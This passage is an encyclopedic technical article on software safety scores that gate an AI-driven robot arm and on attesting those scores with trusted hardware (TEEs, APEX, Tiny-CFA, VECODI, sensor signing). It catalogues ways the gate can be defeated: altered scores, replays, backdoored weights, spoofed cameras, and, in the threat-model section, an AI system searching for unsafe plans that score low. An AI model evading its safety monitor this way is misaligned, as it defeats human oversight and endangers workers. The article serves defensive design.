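# Hardware attestation of software-computed safety scores

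## What a safety score, a threshold and an attestation are

Hardware attestation of software-computed safety scores is a method for controlling when an artificial intelligence (AI) system may act. A program computes a number, called the safety score, for each action the system proposes. A separate component, the gate, compares the score with a fixed threshold and releases or withholds the action. Trusted hardware, meaning a component that the rest of the machine should be unable to alter, supplies evidence, called an attestation, that the agreed program produced the score. The method combines scoring techniques from machine-learning research on uncertainty with attestation techniques from computer security.

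For example, a robot arm in a fenced work cell may start only if a camera model classifies the cell as empty with enough confidence. The model is a neural network that labels each frame "empty" or "occupied". The safety score is one minus the probability that the model assigns to its answer, so a higher score always means less certainty. If the model gives "empty" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03. This is below a threshold of 0.05, so the gate releases the arm. If the probability is 0.93, the score is 0.07 and the gate holds the arm.

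### The abstention rule

Machine-learning researchers call this arrangement selective prediction, or prediction with a reject option, and its theory goes back to work by Chow in 1957. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, write the rule in this form:

answer = f(x) if g(x) < τ, otherwise ⊥

Here x is the input (the camera frame), f(x) is the model's answer, g(x) is the score, τ (tau) is the threshold, and ⊥ stands for "no answer". When the rule returns ⊥, the system sends the case to a human or a stronger model, or gets more data from the sensor. For the arm, that could mean taking a second frame or calling the operator.

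A specification of the rule must define what happens when the score equals the threshold. In Rabanser's own thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), the model gives its answer when g(x) ≤ τ, while the version above requires g(x) < τ. Under the strict version, a score of exactly 0.05 holds the arm.

A more dangerous mistake is to use the rule for accepting answers as the rule for starting the arm. Suppose a person is standing in the cell and the model gives "occupied" a probability of 0.97. The score is again 0.03, so the rule correctly accepts the answer "occupied". A gate that received only the score would start the arm. The gate therefore needs both the answer and the score, and releases the arm only if f(x) is "empty" and g(x) is below 0.05. Alternatively, the designer can define the score as one minus the probability of "empty", whatever the model's answer, and then the gate needs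 only the score.

### Four scores and what they cost

The score in the example is the simplest of four common types. In symbols,

g(x) = 1 − max p(c | x)

where p(c | x) is the probability that the model gives to class c for input x, and the maximum runs over all classes. It costs nothing beyond the one model run that produces the answer. Its weakness, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* notes, is overconfidence on inputs that are ambiguous or that the model cannot recognise at all. A frame from a smeared lens may still come out at 0.97.

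Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities instead of only the largest:

H(p) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

with the sum running over all classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when K classes share it equally. Dividing by log K puts the score between 0 and 1, which is how *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) scales it before withholding every prediction above the threshold. For the arm, with two classes, a probability of 0.97 gives a scaled entropy of 0.19 and a probability of 0.93 gives 0.37. The old threshold of 0.05 corresponds to 0.29. Both scores then put all frames in the same order, so entropy adds nothing here. With three or more classes the two can part ways, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability spreads over the losing classes.

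Entropy also takes a single run to compute. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) separates two causes of high entropy: the input may be ambiguous in itself, or the model may lack the knowledge to judge it. A single entropy value from one model is not enough to distinguish them.

Disagreement among several models can, at least in part. If M models each produce a list of probabilities pₘ, and p̄ is the average of those lists, then

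D(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

or, in words, the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies. Suppose five networks all give "empty" a probability of 0.97. Their disagreement is zero. Now suppose four of them give 0.99 and the fifth gives 0.89. The average is still 0.97 and the simple score is still 0.03, so a gate that used the simple score would treat both cases alike. The disagreement, however, has risen to about 0.02 (with natural logarithms). A plainer alternative is the standard deviation of the five probabilities, which goes from zero to about 0.045. Neither quantity is on the same scale as the simple score, so each needs a threshold of its own.

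Measuring disagreement between predictions takes the most computation of the options. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and runs all of them for every decision. Gillis and Trappenberg give five networks as the common choice, with diminishing returns beyond that. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and runs it many times, with a different random part switched off each time. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which compares methods on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, uses 20 such passes per case. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses 200 and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. On the benchmarks that Gillis and Trappenberg review, ensembles generally do better than dropout when inputs drift away from the training data, which is when a safety gate matters most.

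A spread estimated from a few samples is itself uncertain. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* puts the sampling error of the estimated spread at roughly 16% for 20 dropout passes and 35% for five ensemble members. An ensemble is sampled once, during training, whereas dropout draws new samples for every decision, so anyone who can rerun the passes freely can repeat them until they get a low score. The source of the random numbers is therefore part of the score program, which here means everything that determines the score: code, model weights, input processing, libraries and settings.

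For language models, the opinions often come from sampling one model several times. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Cole and colleagues in which the consistency of sampled answers generally worked better than the model's likelihoods, particularly for ambiguous questions.

The last type of score measures how far an input lies from the training data. The network turns each frame into a list of internal features, z. Before deployment, the developer computes the average feature list μ for each class of training frames, and a matrix C that describes how the features vary around those averages. The score, the Mahalanobis distance, is then

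d(x) = min √[(z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)]

with the minimum taken over the classes. In words, it is the distance to the centre of the nearest cluster of training frames, scaled by a measure of spread that all the clusters share. A work cell under new lighting might score high here even though the model still gives "empty" 0.97.

Computing a distance score takes one model run and a little arithmetic. Gillis and Trappenberg rate the best distance methods as equal to deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs, though they repeat a warning that the results are sensitive to architecture and training choices. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) attributes this sensitivity to the geometry of the learned features. If the network maps an unfamiliar frame close to familiar ones, the distance is small and the score is wrong.

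| Score | Model runs per decision | What the machine has to store | Randomness at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus highest probability | 1 | 1 model | None |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 model | None |
| Disagreement, ensemble | M, commonly 5 | M models | None |
| Disagreement, dropout | 20 to 200 in the examples above | 1 model | Yes |
| Distance from training data | 1 | 1 model, class averages, matrix C | None |

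### Where the score is computed

A score can come from ordinary software, from software protected or checked by trusted hardware, or from a purpose-built circuit whose wiring computes the uncertainty. Ordinary software is the cheapest and the easiest to update, but the score the gate receives is then only as trustworthy as the machine that sent it.

That is a weak ground, because whoever controls ordinary software can alter it to report a low score. An intruder on the arm's controller, or an operator tired of stoppages, can change one line to return 0.01 for every frame without having to fool the camera model. Changing the model also works. Rabanser and colleagues prove that the owner of a network can rebuild it so that its confidence shifts in a chosen region of inputs while every other output stays the same. Their concern is lenders who lower confidence in order to turn people away, but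 the same construction can raise it, so a check has to cover the weights as well as the code. Asking the software to identify itself does not help either. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a vehicle-to-roadside test system in which a microcontroller answers each query with a fingerprint of its own firmware, and notes that firmware under an adversary's control can send the expected fingerprint instead. The evidence therefore has to come from a component that the altered software cannot reach.

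### The parts of an attestation

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file or message of any length. Changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input with the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, can therefore represent a program together with gigabytes of model weights in 32 bytes.

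The holder of a private key can use it to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area where the processor shields code and data from the operating system and other software. The processor encrypts the contents before they go to memory and decrypts them only for computation, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA are current examples.

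When a TEE starts, the hardware takes a measurement, a hash of the code and data that it loads. Measurements are often built up in layers. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for attestation, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a device whose read-only memory measures the bootloader, which measures the operating system kernel. Each layer measures the next before starting it, so no layer after the first has to measure itself. A measurement covers only what the hardware loaded. A proof of execution is stronger evidence, showing that the program then ran to completion and produced a particular output.

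The hardware signs its measurements with an attestation key, a private key that ordinary software on the device should never be able to read. An attacker who obtains the key can sign false statements about any program. Birkholz and colleagues therefore also require protection at the factory, where the key or its certificate is created.

A signature proves little unless the key belongs to genuine hardware, and the manufacturer's certificate chain establishes that it does. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The chain leads from the chip's key, through one or more intermediate certificates, to a root that the checking party stored in advance. Birkholz and colleagues also allow the checking party to store one device's key directly, so that it accepts that device but no others from the same manufacturer. This narrower option may suit the owner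 of a single work cell.

The verifier is the party or component that checks an attestation against the expected measurements. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish it from the relying party, which acts on the result. In the example, the relying party is the gate. The verifier and relying party may be on the same machine. Birkholz and colleagues also list a use similar to the robot arm, in which equipment in power grids, traffic control or hazardous chemical processing accepts commands only from devices whose attestation satisfies a policy.

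### One attestation from start to finish

Remote attestation joins these parts so that one machine can check the software on another without inspecting it directly. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prove that a published safety filter ran before a chatbot replied. The same procedure works for the arm with small changes.

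1. Before installation, the verifier's operator computes the measurement that the approved score program, weights included, ought to produce, and stores it.
2. The arm's controller starts. The TEE loads the score program, and the hardware takes the measurement m.
3. When the arm requests a start, the verifier sends a nonce n, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The score program receives the frame x, runs the camera model and obtains the result r: "empty", with a score of 0.03.
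5. The program computes d = Hash(x, r, n) and passes it to the hardware, which signs m and d together with the attestation key.
6. The verifier follows the signature up the certificate chain, compares m with the stored value, and recomputes d from the nonce it sent and from the frame and result it received.
7. If every check succeeds, the gate compares 0.03 with 0.05 and, since the answer is "empty", starts the arm.

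The hash d in step 5 provides the binding, so nobody can later attach the signature to a different frame or a lower score. The nonce provides freshness. Without it, an intruder could record the attestation and its frame during a quiet night shift and replay them when somebody is in the cell. A timestamp would also provide freshness, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no clock inside the protected area and cannot trust the one outside.

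The checks in step 6 catch different kinds of interference, as Jin and colleagues showed on their own system. When they changed a line of the filter's code, the measurement failed to match in all 10 trials. When they changed a random byte of the attestation, the signature was invalid in all 100 trials. When they changed the chatbot's response, the hash d was wrong in all 100 trials. These results show that the implementation works as designed, but they don't show whether it would withstand a capable attacker, because none of the trials involved attacking the hardware or the key.

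Speed may matter more to a builder. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the TEE in that experiment, producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took about 5. An arm that starts a few times a minute can easily tolerate this delay, but it is too long for attesting every frame from a 30-frames-per-second camera separately, because a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds.

### The trusted computing base

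The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must be free of exploitable faults for the guarantee to hold. For the arm, it contains the processor and its firmware, the score program, the verifier with its stored measurements, and the gate. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for software that checks attestations, says a verifier would accept a false state only if the TEE, the cryptography, the certificate infrastructure, the freshness mechanism or the policy that defines an acceptable measurement failed. It also acknowledges that no attestation system detects checking software that is authorised but faulty.

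The controller's operating system can stay outside the base only if it cannot substitute the camera's frames. An intruder who takes over the operating system can keep the arm from starting, by withholding frames or blocking messages, but cannot change the score that the program computes for a given frame. If the frames pass through the operating system unprotected, however, the intruder can give the genuine program an old picture of an empty cell with the fresh nonce, and the resulting low score passes every check in step 6. One remedy is to have the camera sign each frame together with the nonce and the score program check the signature, but the camera then belongs to the base as well. Keeping the operating system out of the base is the main benefit of the construction. Engineers try to keep the base small because people can examine a few thousand lines of code far more thoroughly than a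 few million. A safety score makes this harder, because the score program adds a neural network and its libraries to the base.

Attestation does not detect or correct errors inside the score program. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) applies attestation to scores that a language model gives to research proposals, and notes that it certifies that the correct model processed the unmodified input, not that the decision was good. If the camera model gives "empty" a confidence of 0.97 while a technician kneels behind a pallet, the hardware will sign the resulting score of 0.03 like any other. Only tests on frames with known contents can establish calibration, the agreement between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

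## Deciding what has to be proved before an action is released

The explanation "the arm started because its score was below 0.05" is reassuring only if eight claims are true. If any one of them is false, the arm can start at the wrong time, even if the other seven are true.

1. The input is genuine. If someone has knocked the camera round to face the neighbouring cell, the program correctly scores the wrong place.
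2. The agreed weights and code computed the score. If an update fails and leaves last year's model running, the arm depends on a model that never saw the tall pallets now in the cell.
3. The program ran to the end. If it stops after two of five ensemble members and those two agree, the disagreement is zero, whatever the other three would have answered.
4. The score came from this run. If the run produces 0.40 and other software changes the message to 0.03, the arm starts.
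5. The score belongs to this action and this moment. A score for a slow move along the left wall does not justify a fast swing to the right, and a score from twenty seconds ago does not cover a person who has walked in since.
6. The gate used the agreed threshold. If someone raises it from 0.05 to 0.50, a frame that the model considers 60% likely to be empty is enough.
7. The action cannot bypass the gate. If another program can send a start command straight to the motor controller, the arm moves even though the gate has withheld its release.
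8. The score tracks danger. If every person in the training frames wore a bright jacket, the model may give "empty" a probability of 0.97 when someone in grey overalls is in the cell.

Attesting the score program proves only part of what must be established before an action is released. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes et al., 2026) presents a proof of execution for neural networks on small microcontrollers. It treats a result as invalid if someone forged it without running the program, if it came from another device or model, or if the run was incomplete or used different code. The device matters in a factory with two identical arms, where a genuine score for the empty left cell must not start the right arm. Such a proof does not by itself show which threshold the gate applied, whether another route leads to the motors, or whether the score means anything.

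Tying a score to an action takes extra care when one model proposes the action and another judges it. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a monitor model checks whether another model's output would leak private data. The hardware signs the verdict together with the identity of the monitor and the earlier signed statement about the output. The arm's score program can similarly tie its score to the exact motion command by including a hash of that command in what the hardware signs.

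Only testing can support the claim that the score tracks danger, but attestation can make a test result harder to fake. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs a test suite inside a TEE and signs the result together with hashes of the model and the test. An insurer could then confirm that the weights in the arm's controller are the ones that passed. Someone must still judge whether the test frames resemble the real cell. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly point out that, for treaties, proving a model scores below a limit on some risk evaluation does not establish that the limit addresses the risk.

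### Who might make a claim false

How much effort each claim deserves depends on who might want to falsify it. The table gives one example of what each adversary could do if the machine had no protection.

| Claim | Malware on the host | The machine's operator | Someone with physical access | The model's supplier | An AI system that can run code on the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine input | Replaces frames | Stages the scene | Swaps the camera | – | Replaces frames |
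| Agreed weights and code | Edits either | Installs another version | Rewrites firmware | Ships a different version from the one tested | Edits either |
| Complete execution | Interrupts the run | Interrupts the run | Disturbs power or clock | Hides an early exit in the code | Interrupts the run |
| Score from this run | Alters the message | Alters the message | Alters signals on the board | – | Alters the message |
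| This action and moment | Replays an old score | Replays an old score | Delays the start signal | – | Swaps the action after scoring |
| Agreed threshold | Edits it | Sets it higher | Edits it through a debug port | – | Edits it |
| No bypass | Commands the motors directly | Rewires the motors | Rewires the motors | – | Commands the motors directly |
| Score tracks danger | – | Chooses an easy test | Places an object that misleads the model | Plants a backdoor | Searches for unsafe actions that score low |

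An AI system with access to the host has nearly the same reach as malware, but it may also choose the actions that the gate evaluates. If it plans the arm's movements, can submit as many plans as it likes and sees every score, it can search for a plan that scores low without being safe, and every attestation along the way would be valid. A limit on attempts makes this search harder. Kiri and colleagues include such a limit for a different reason, to stop users from reconstructing the model through large numbers of queries. Trusted code counts the runs and starts no more once the count reaches the limit.

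A supplier can make the score wrong without touching the machine. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems that act physically, describes poisoned training data that leaves a backdoor in a model's weights, inactive until a particular scene triggers it. A yellow cone on the floor, for example, could make the camera model answer "empty" with 0.99. Comparing hashes does not reveal the backdoor, because the approved weights already contain it. Kiri and colleagues assume a trusted supplier, because one who wanted false results could simply provide a different model. That assumption is reasonable for a proof about execution, but a builder who buys the camera model still needs another way to guard against a dishonest supplier.

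An attacker with physical access can use routes that no software check on the host covers. Feng and colleagues note that an unlocked debug port, which engineers use for diagnosis and repair, can let an attacker change actuator thresholds silently. A device on the cable to a servomotor can also alter commands after the gate has released them. A later section covers attacks on the trusted chip itself.

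The operator is the hardest case, because the gate may exist either to protect the operator or to restrain them. A factory owner who fears malware can keep the approved measurements, the threshold and the gate locked up on site, and the design may protect them well. But it gives almost no assurance to a safety inspector or an insurer who relies on the same gate. The owner can add a modified program to the approved list, raise the threshold or wire around the gate, and every signature will still be valid. The owner also has unlimited time alone with the hardware, and Kiri and colleagues exclude physical attacks, as is usual for their type of TEE.

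Software logs don't solve this, because they come from the system under suspicion. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares the remedy to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. Sokolov also tested a small version using a software emulation of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that accumulates measurements and signs them. A changed model measurement, a replayed statement and a forged outcome each failed the corresponding check. However, the model measurement was a stand-in value and the test used no real chip, so the experiment shows that the parts work together but gives little evidence about whether the design would resist tampering by a determined owner.

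An owner can also choose what the trusted hardware loads. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large generative models, considers a server owner who loads a software image with a backdoor or attaches a graphics processor (GPU) without TEE protection. A verifier can detect the altered image because the processor measures it before starting it, and can detect the unprotected GPU because the response lacks the evidence a protected one would supply. These checks help only if someone other than the owner runs the verifier and decides which measurements are acceptable. To guard against the operator, the inspector therefore has to hold the list of approved measurements and set the threshold. The gate also has to be where the operator cannot open it unnoticed, perhaps inside a sealed motor drive.

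If the operator is a state, even the chip's manufacturer may be an adversary. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification features built into AI chips. They expect states to be able to bypass such features until research makes substantial progress.

### What to measure beyond the boot code

A TEE's startup measurement misses whatever the score program loads later. Feng and colleagues point out that a robot typically loads its model weights after boot, so that they need a separate check before use. For the arm, the measurements have to cover:

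- the weights, in the form in which the processor uses them;
- the preprocessing, such as cropping, resizing and colour conversion;
- the numerical libraries, the GPU and its driver;
- the settings of the score, such as the number of networks or dropout passes, and the source of random numbers;
- stored reference data, such as the class averages and the matrix C of a distance score;
- the threshold, and the rule for a score that equals it.

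The form of the weights matters because developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. This changes the outputs slightly, so results from testing the original may not hold for the quantized model. *Attestable Audits* therefore hashes the two models separately.

Preprocessing is easy to overlook. If a crop setting cuts off the left third of each frame, anyone standing there is missing from the input, but the hash of the model's weights stays the same.

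Numerical libraries are on the list because computers round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU that adds thousands of terms in a varying order can produce slightly different scores for the same frame. The difference changes a decision only if the score is very close to the threshold, but it prevents an inspector from confirming a logged score by recomputing it exactly. For scores that use random numbers, Sokolov writes that recording the seed is enough only if the program resets the random number generator under a fixed algorithm. Otherwise the record has to include the generator's full state.

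Hashing gigabytes of weights again for each decision would take too long. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* avoids this by having the hardware sign one statement about the model and including that statement in the signed hash for each later result. A change to the model then invalidates everything derived from it, provided that no other software can write to the weights once they are in memory. Values that may legitimately change between decisions can go into the statement for each decision instead. Kiri and colleagues handle preprocessing parameters and sensor settings this way, as public inputs that the signed proof covers. The verifier must then check that the values are acceptable, because the signature will be valid even if a crop setting is bad.

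### A correct score for the wrong picture

The agreed program can run correctly on false inputs. *Hermes Seal* (2026), a system that lets a vehicle prove facts about its perception outputs to others, assumes the inputs to the proof are intact. It does not enforce that the claimed model ran on real sensor data, which the paper leaves to future work with TEEs.

An attacker can substitute the picture in the operating system, on the cable, inside the camera or in front of the lens. If the protected code reads the sensor itself, the image no longer passes through the operating system. Kiri and colleagues package the sensor driver and the neural network as one program, which fetches an image and immediately classifies it. A valid proof shows that this program obtained the image, and the verifier doesn't need to see it. In a test with a real camera, each classification took about 1,428 milliseconds,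 less than one millisecond longer than without protection, not counting the time to sign the proof. However, the driver must now be correct too, because a fault anywhere in the combined program can invalidate the result.

Direct reading protects the path only as far as the connector. If someone unplugs the camera and attaches a device that plays a recording, the protected code reads the recording and the proof is still valid. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes this weakness in the link that most phones and professional cameras use between the image sensor and the processor. The link in its standard form neither encrypts nor authenticates the pixels, so a trusted device can sign fabricated video as its own. The MIPI Alliance, the industry body behind the link, now publishes specifications for authenticating the components and protecting the integrity of the image data. It designed them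 for cars, but it also names industrial machine vision as a use, which would include the arm's camera.

Signing the data inside the sensor goes further, since the signature stays with the picture wherever it travels. Apple (2026) introduced this in a consumer product in September 2026, with a camera mode called Reference Image. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) summarises its two signatures as

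σ_S = Sign_S(R ‖ h)

σ_E = Sign_E(H(σ_S) ‖ M)

Here R is the array of raw pixels, h is a hash of the timestamp and device information, M is selected camera metadata, H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The sensor makes the first signature with a key that, according to Apple, never leaves it. The phone's security processor makes the second, which covers the first. At the factory, Apple also records which sensor belongs to which phone. As Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* explains, this should stop someone from removing a genuine sensor and using it elsewhere to pass off false photographs.

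A gate would need two changes to this scheme. Apple uses signed timestamps from its servers to establish when a photograph was taken, and an offline phone keeps the last one it received until it reconnects. The resulting window may be good enough for a news photograph, but the arm needs a frame from the last fraction of a second, so the sensor must also sign the verifier's nonce. The signature covers raw pixels, whereas a model that takes camera input is usually given a processed image. The score program must therefore check the signature and then process the pixels itself, and its measurement must include the code for both steps.

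Checking the picture after the camera has processed it is weaker. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, considers camera firmware that removes an object before authentication. Its defence is to repeat the reported processing steps on 100 random patches of 64 by 64 pixels and compare the results. The proposal acknowledges that sampling could miss a targeted edit. In a frame of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, 100 such patches would entirely miss an altered area of 200 by 400 pixels about 35% of the time. That area could easily contain a person at the back of the cell. Engadget reports that Apple's mode prevents the sensor's firmware from modifying the captured data.

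Signatures don't protect against a false scene in front of the lens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that when Apple published its design, developers objected that a signed photograph could be a photograph of a screen. Similarly, if a tablet were clamped in front of the arm's camera, the signed image would show a false scene but still have genuine pixels and a fresh nonce. Software can look for traces of a screen, such as the moiré patterns that arise when two fine grids overlap, but *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) notes that high-resolution displays leave fewer of them. Such a detector would also add another model with its own error rate.

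Comparing different kinds of sensor is more promising. A laser scanner or a pressure mat would still register a person while the camera films a tablet. Feng and colleagues stress that this works only with enough trustworthy sensors. Attackers have used timed laser pulses to add false objects to a laser scanner's data and to hide real ones, so the scanner can't be assumed trustworthy. With three sensors and a majority vote, an attacker has to deceive two. Letting any one sensor stop the arm is better when stopping is safe, because the attacker then has to deceive all three. However, this rule causes more needless stops. If each sensor independently reports a person by mistake in 1% of starts, the arm stops needlessly in about 3%.

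Even combined, these measures cannot rule out a real scene that misleads working sensors. A printed pattern can make a model misclassify an image, and a person can be off the mat and out of view of the camera and scanner. A work cell therefore still needs protection that does not depend on the score, such as a switch on the fence door that cuts power to the motors. Feng and colleagues recommend that such stopping functions remain effective even when an attacker controls the main application controller.

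## Running the score program in trusted hardware and proving that it ran

When the gate receives the answer "empty", a score of 0.03 and a valid signature, how much the signature proves depends on which of three methods the device used. Remote attestation shows only that the device held the agreed score program when the hardware measured it, whereas a proof of execution covers the complete run and its output. Control-flow attestation also records the path the processor took through the program, so the verifier can compare it with the permitted paths.

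Remote attestation alone is weak protection for a score, because malware can falsify the score while each measurement of the agreed program remains correct. It can send a made-up score, such as 0.03, without running the program, or overwrite the program's result afterwards. It can also replace the program after one check and restore it before the next, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

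Stronger evidence adds more overhead. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2024) compares a series of designs on an open-source version of the MSP430, a small, cheap microcontroller. The table gives the added hardware as a share of the processor core, and the average growth of the program that the evidence covers.

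| Evidence | Design | What it newly detects | Added logic | Added registers | Program growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | VRASED | Modified programs | 2% | 4.5% | None |
| Proof of execution | APEX | Missing or incomplete runs, exchanged outputs | 16% | 6% | None |
| Control-flow attestation | Tiny-CFA | Runs that left the permitted path | 16% | 6% | 85% |
| Data-flow attestation | DIALED | Corrupted values on a permitted path | 16% | 6% | 130% |

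A separate module, RATA, addresses malware that replaces a program and then restores it. Its hardware records the latest change to program memory, and the attestation covers that record. On an 8 MHz chip, attesting only the record takes about 50 milliseconds, while attesting the whole memory takes about a second for 8 kB.

### How APEX proves that a run finished

APEX was the first design to provide proofs of execution on such small devices. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) presented it under an earlier name, VAPE. The target chips have a few kilobytes of memory and no operating system, so they could not hold the arm's camera model. APEX is still worth studying closely because it lists every condition that must hold before a verifier can conclude that a program ran.

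The executable region of memory holds the program, and the output region holds its result. The metadata region holds the verifier's random challenge, the boundaries of the other two regions, and a bit named EXEC. Software can read EXEC, but only a hardware module that monitors the processor's signals can change it.

1. The verifier sends a challenge and the boundaries of the two regions.
2. Ordinary software on the device copies these values into the metadata. Nobody has to trust this software, because wrong values lead to a proof that the verifier rejects.
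3. The processor jumps to the first instruction of the executable region, and the hardware sets EXEC to 1.
4. The program reads its sensor, computes the result and writes it to the output region.
5. Attestation code in read-only memory computes the proof H.
6. The verifier computes H for itself, using the program it expects, the output it received and EXEC = 1. It accepts the output only if the two values match.

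In simplified form, the proof is

H = HMAC(KDF(K, challenge), executable region, output region, metadata)

where K is a secret key that the device shares with the verifier and that only the attestation code can read. KDF turns K and the challenge into a one-time key, and HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without that key. EXEC is part of the metadata, so a device on which EXEC is 0 cannot produce the value that the verifier expects.

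The hardware clears EXEC immediately if:

- an interrupt occurs while the program runs;
- the processor enters the executable region anywhere except at the first instruction, or leaves it anywhere except at the last;
- anything writes to the executable region or the metadata;
- other software writes to the output region;
- a peripheral writes to the output region by direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the processor, or uses DMA at all during the run;
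- the region boundaries are invalid;
- the device resets.

After that, only a new run from the first instruction can set EXEC to 1 again.

Each rule blocks a specific attack. If malware could change the executable region after a run, it could run its own program, copy the agreed one over it and then request a proof. If it could change the challenge, it could run the genuine program while the work cell is empty, keep EXEC at 1, and combine the old result with a new challenge that arrives when somebody is in the cell. In APEX, writing the new challenge clears EXEC, so the run has to begin after the challenge arrives.

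SMART, an older design, attests the program first and then jumps to it. This order proves only that the program started. Malware can then interrupt the program and never resume it, without the verifier finding out. APEX runs the program first and attests afterwards.

The proof that APEX works as intended is unusually thorough. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues checked the hardware module with a model checker, a tool that tests every reachable state of a design against formal rules. The check took about three minutes on a desktop computer. They also proved that forging H would require breaking the underlying attestation scheme or HMAC. Both results assume that the processor follows its specification and that nobody physically attacks the chip.

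APEX does not slow the program down, because its hardware works in parallel with the processor. But computing H takes about 900 milliseconds for 8 kB on an 8 MHz chip, and the time grows in proportion to the size of the code and output. A score program ten times larger would need about nine seconds on the same chip, which is one reason designs for neural networks measure the model once and refer to it afterwards.

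### When the right program takes the wrong path

A valid APEX proof does not rule out an attack that hijacks the program while it runs. Suppose the score program copies each camera frame into a buffer without checking the frame's length. An attacker who controls the camera feed sends an oversized frame, which overruns the buffer and overwrites a return address, the stored value that determines where the processor continues after a function. The processor then skips the neural network and jumps to the instructions that output "empty" with whatever low number is in memory.

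If the false address lay outside the executable region, the processor would leave the region at the wrong place and EXEC would drop to 0. But a jump within the region breaks none of the rules, because the code is unmodified, the run reaches the last instruction, and the program itself has written the output. APEX relies on the verifier having looked for such faults beforehand, for example by fuzzing (feeding the program large numbers of malformed inputs).

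Control-flow attestation can expose the jump. In *Tiny-CFA* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik, 2020), a tool rewrites the program before installation so that every jump, branch and return also records its destination in a log. The log grows down from the top of APEX's output region, while the ordinary results grow up from the bottom. The APEX proof covers the whole region, so it covers the log too. In the example, the verifier would find in the log a return to an address from which no legitimate call came.

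A hijacked program can write to its own output region, so it could try to remove evidence from the log. The rewriting tool therefore adds a check after every write whose address is unknown in advance, and the program stops if the write landed in the log. The program also stops when the log is full, so that new entries can't wrap round and overwrite old ones.

This kind of rewriting increased running time by between 2% and 65% on three small applications: a syringe pump, a fire sensor and an ultrasonic range finder. For a neural network, the size of the log is the bigger problem. A loop that repeats a million times produces at least a million entries, which take up at least 2 MB at two bytes each, while an MSP430 can address only 64 kB in total. In their later overview, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues accept that the technique is still limited to simple, self-contained operations.

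The log also misses attacks that change only data. If the oversized frame overwrites the stored probability instead of the return address, the processor follows a normal path and outputs a false score. DIALED addresses this by also logging the program's inputs, so the verifier can repeat the whole computation. But a verifier with the camera frame and enough computing power to repeat the run could compute the score itself.

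For the arm, handling input carefully is probably a better use of effort than logging every loop. The neural network does mostly the same arithmetic for every frame. The code most open to hijacking is the much smaller part that handles variable-length data from outside, such as an image decoder. A builder can fix the frame size, check every length and test that code heavily.

### VECODI: a neural network on a microcontroller

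VECODI, the June 2026 design by Kiri and colleagues, provides a proof of execution on a chip large enough to run a small image classifier. It uses TrustZone-M, a TEE built into Arm microcontrollers, to divide the chip into a Secure World for keys and attestation code and a Normal World for everything else. The test board has a 110 MHz processor, 192 kB of working memory for the Normal World and 64 kB for the Secure World.

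The paper rejects three simpler layouts:

- *Everything in the Normal World.* This is fast and easy to install, but malware can read the model and steal the attestation key, and with the key it can sign any result.
- *Everything in the Secure World.* This protects the model and the key from malware, but it puts a large inference library next to the key, where one fault in the library could expose it. The test model needs about 76 kB and would not fit. Hardware accelerators for neural networks usually belong to the Normal World too.
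- *A split model.* A few private layers run in the Secure World and the rest outside. The split saves secure memory, but the Secure World still needs an inference library, switching between worlds takes time, and the outer layers have no protection.

VECODI instead adds a third environment, called Shangri-La, between the two worlds. It relies on a TrustZone-M feature that lets the Secure World reclassify memory as secure or non-secure while the chip is running.

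1. At the factory, the Secure World stores a hash that identifies the program and model, a decryption key for the private layers and the model owner's public key.
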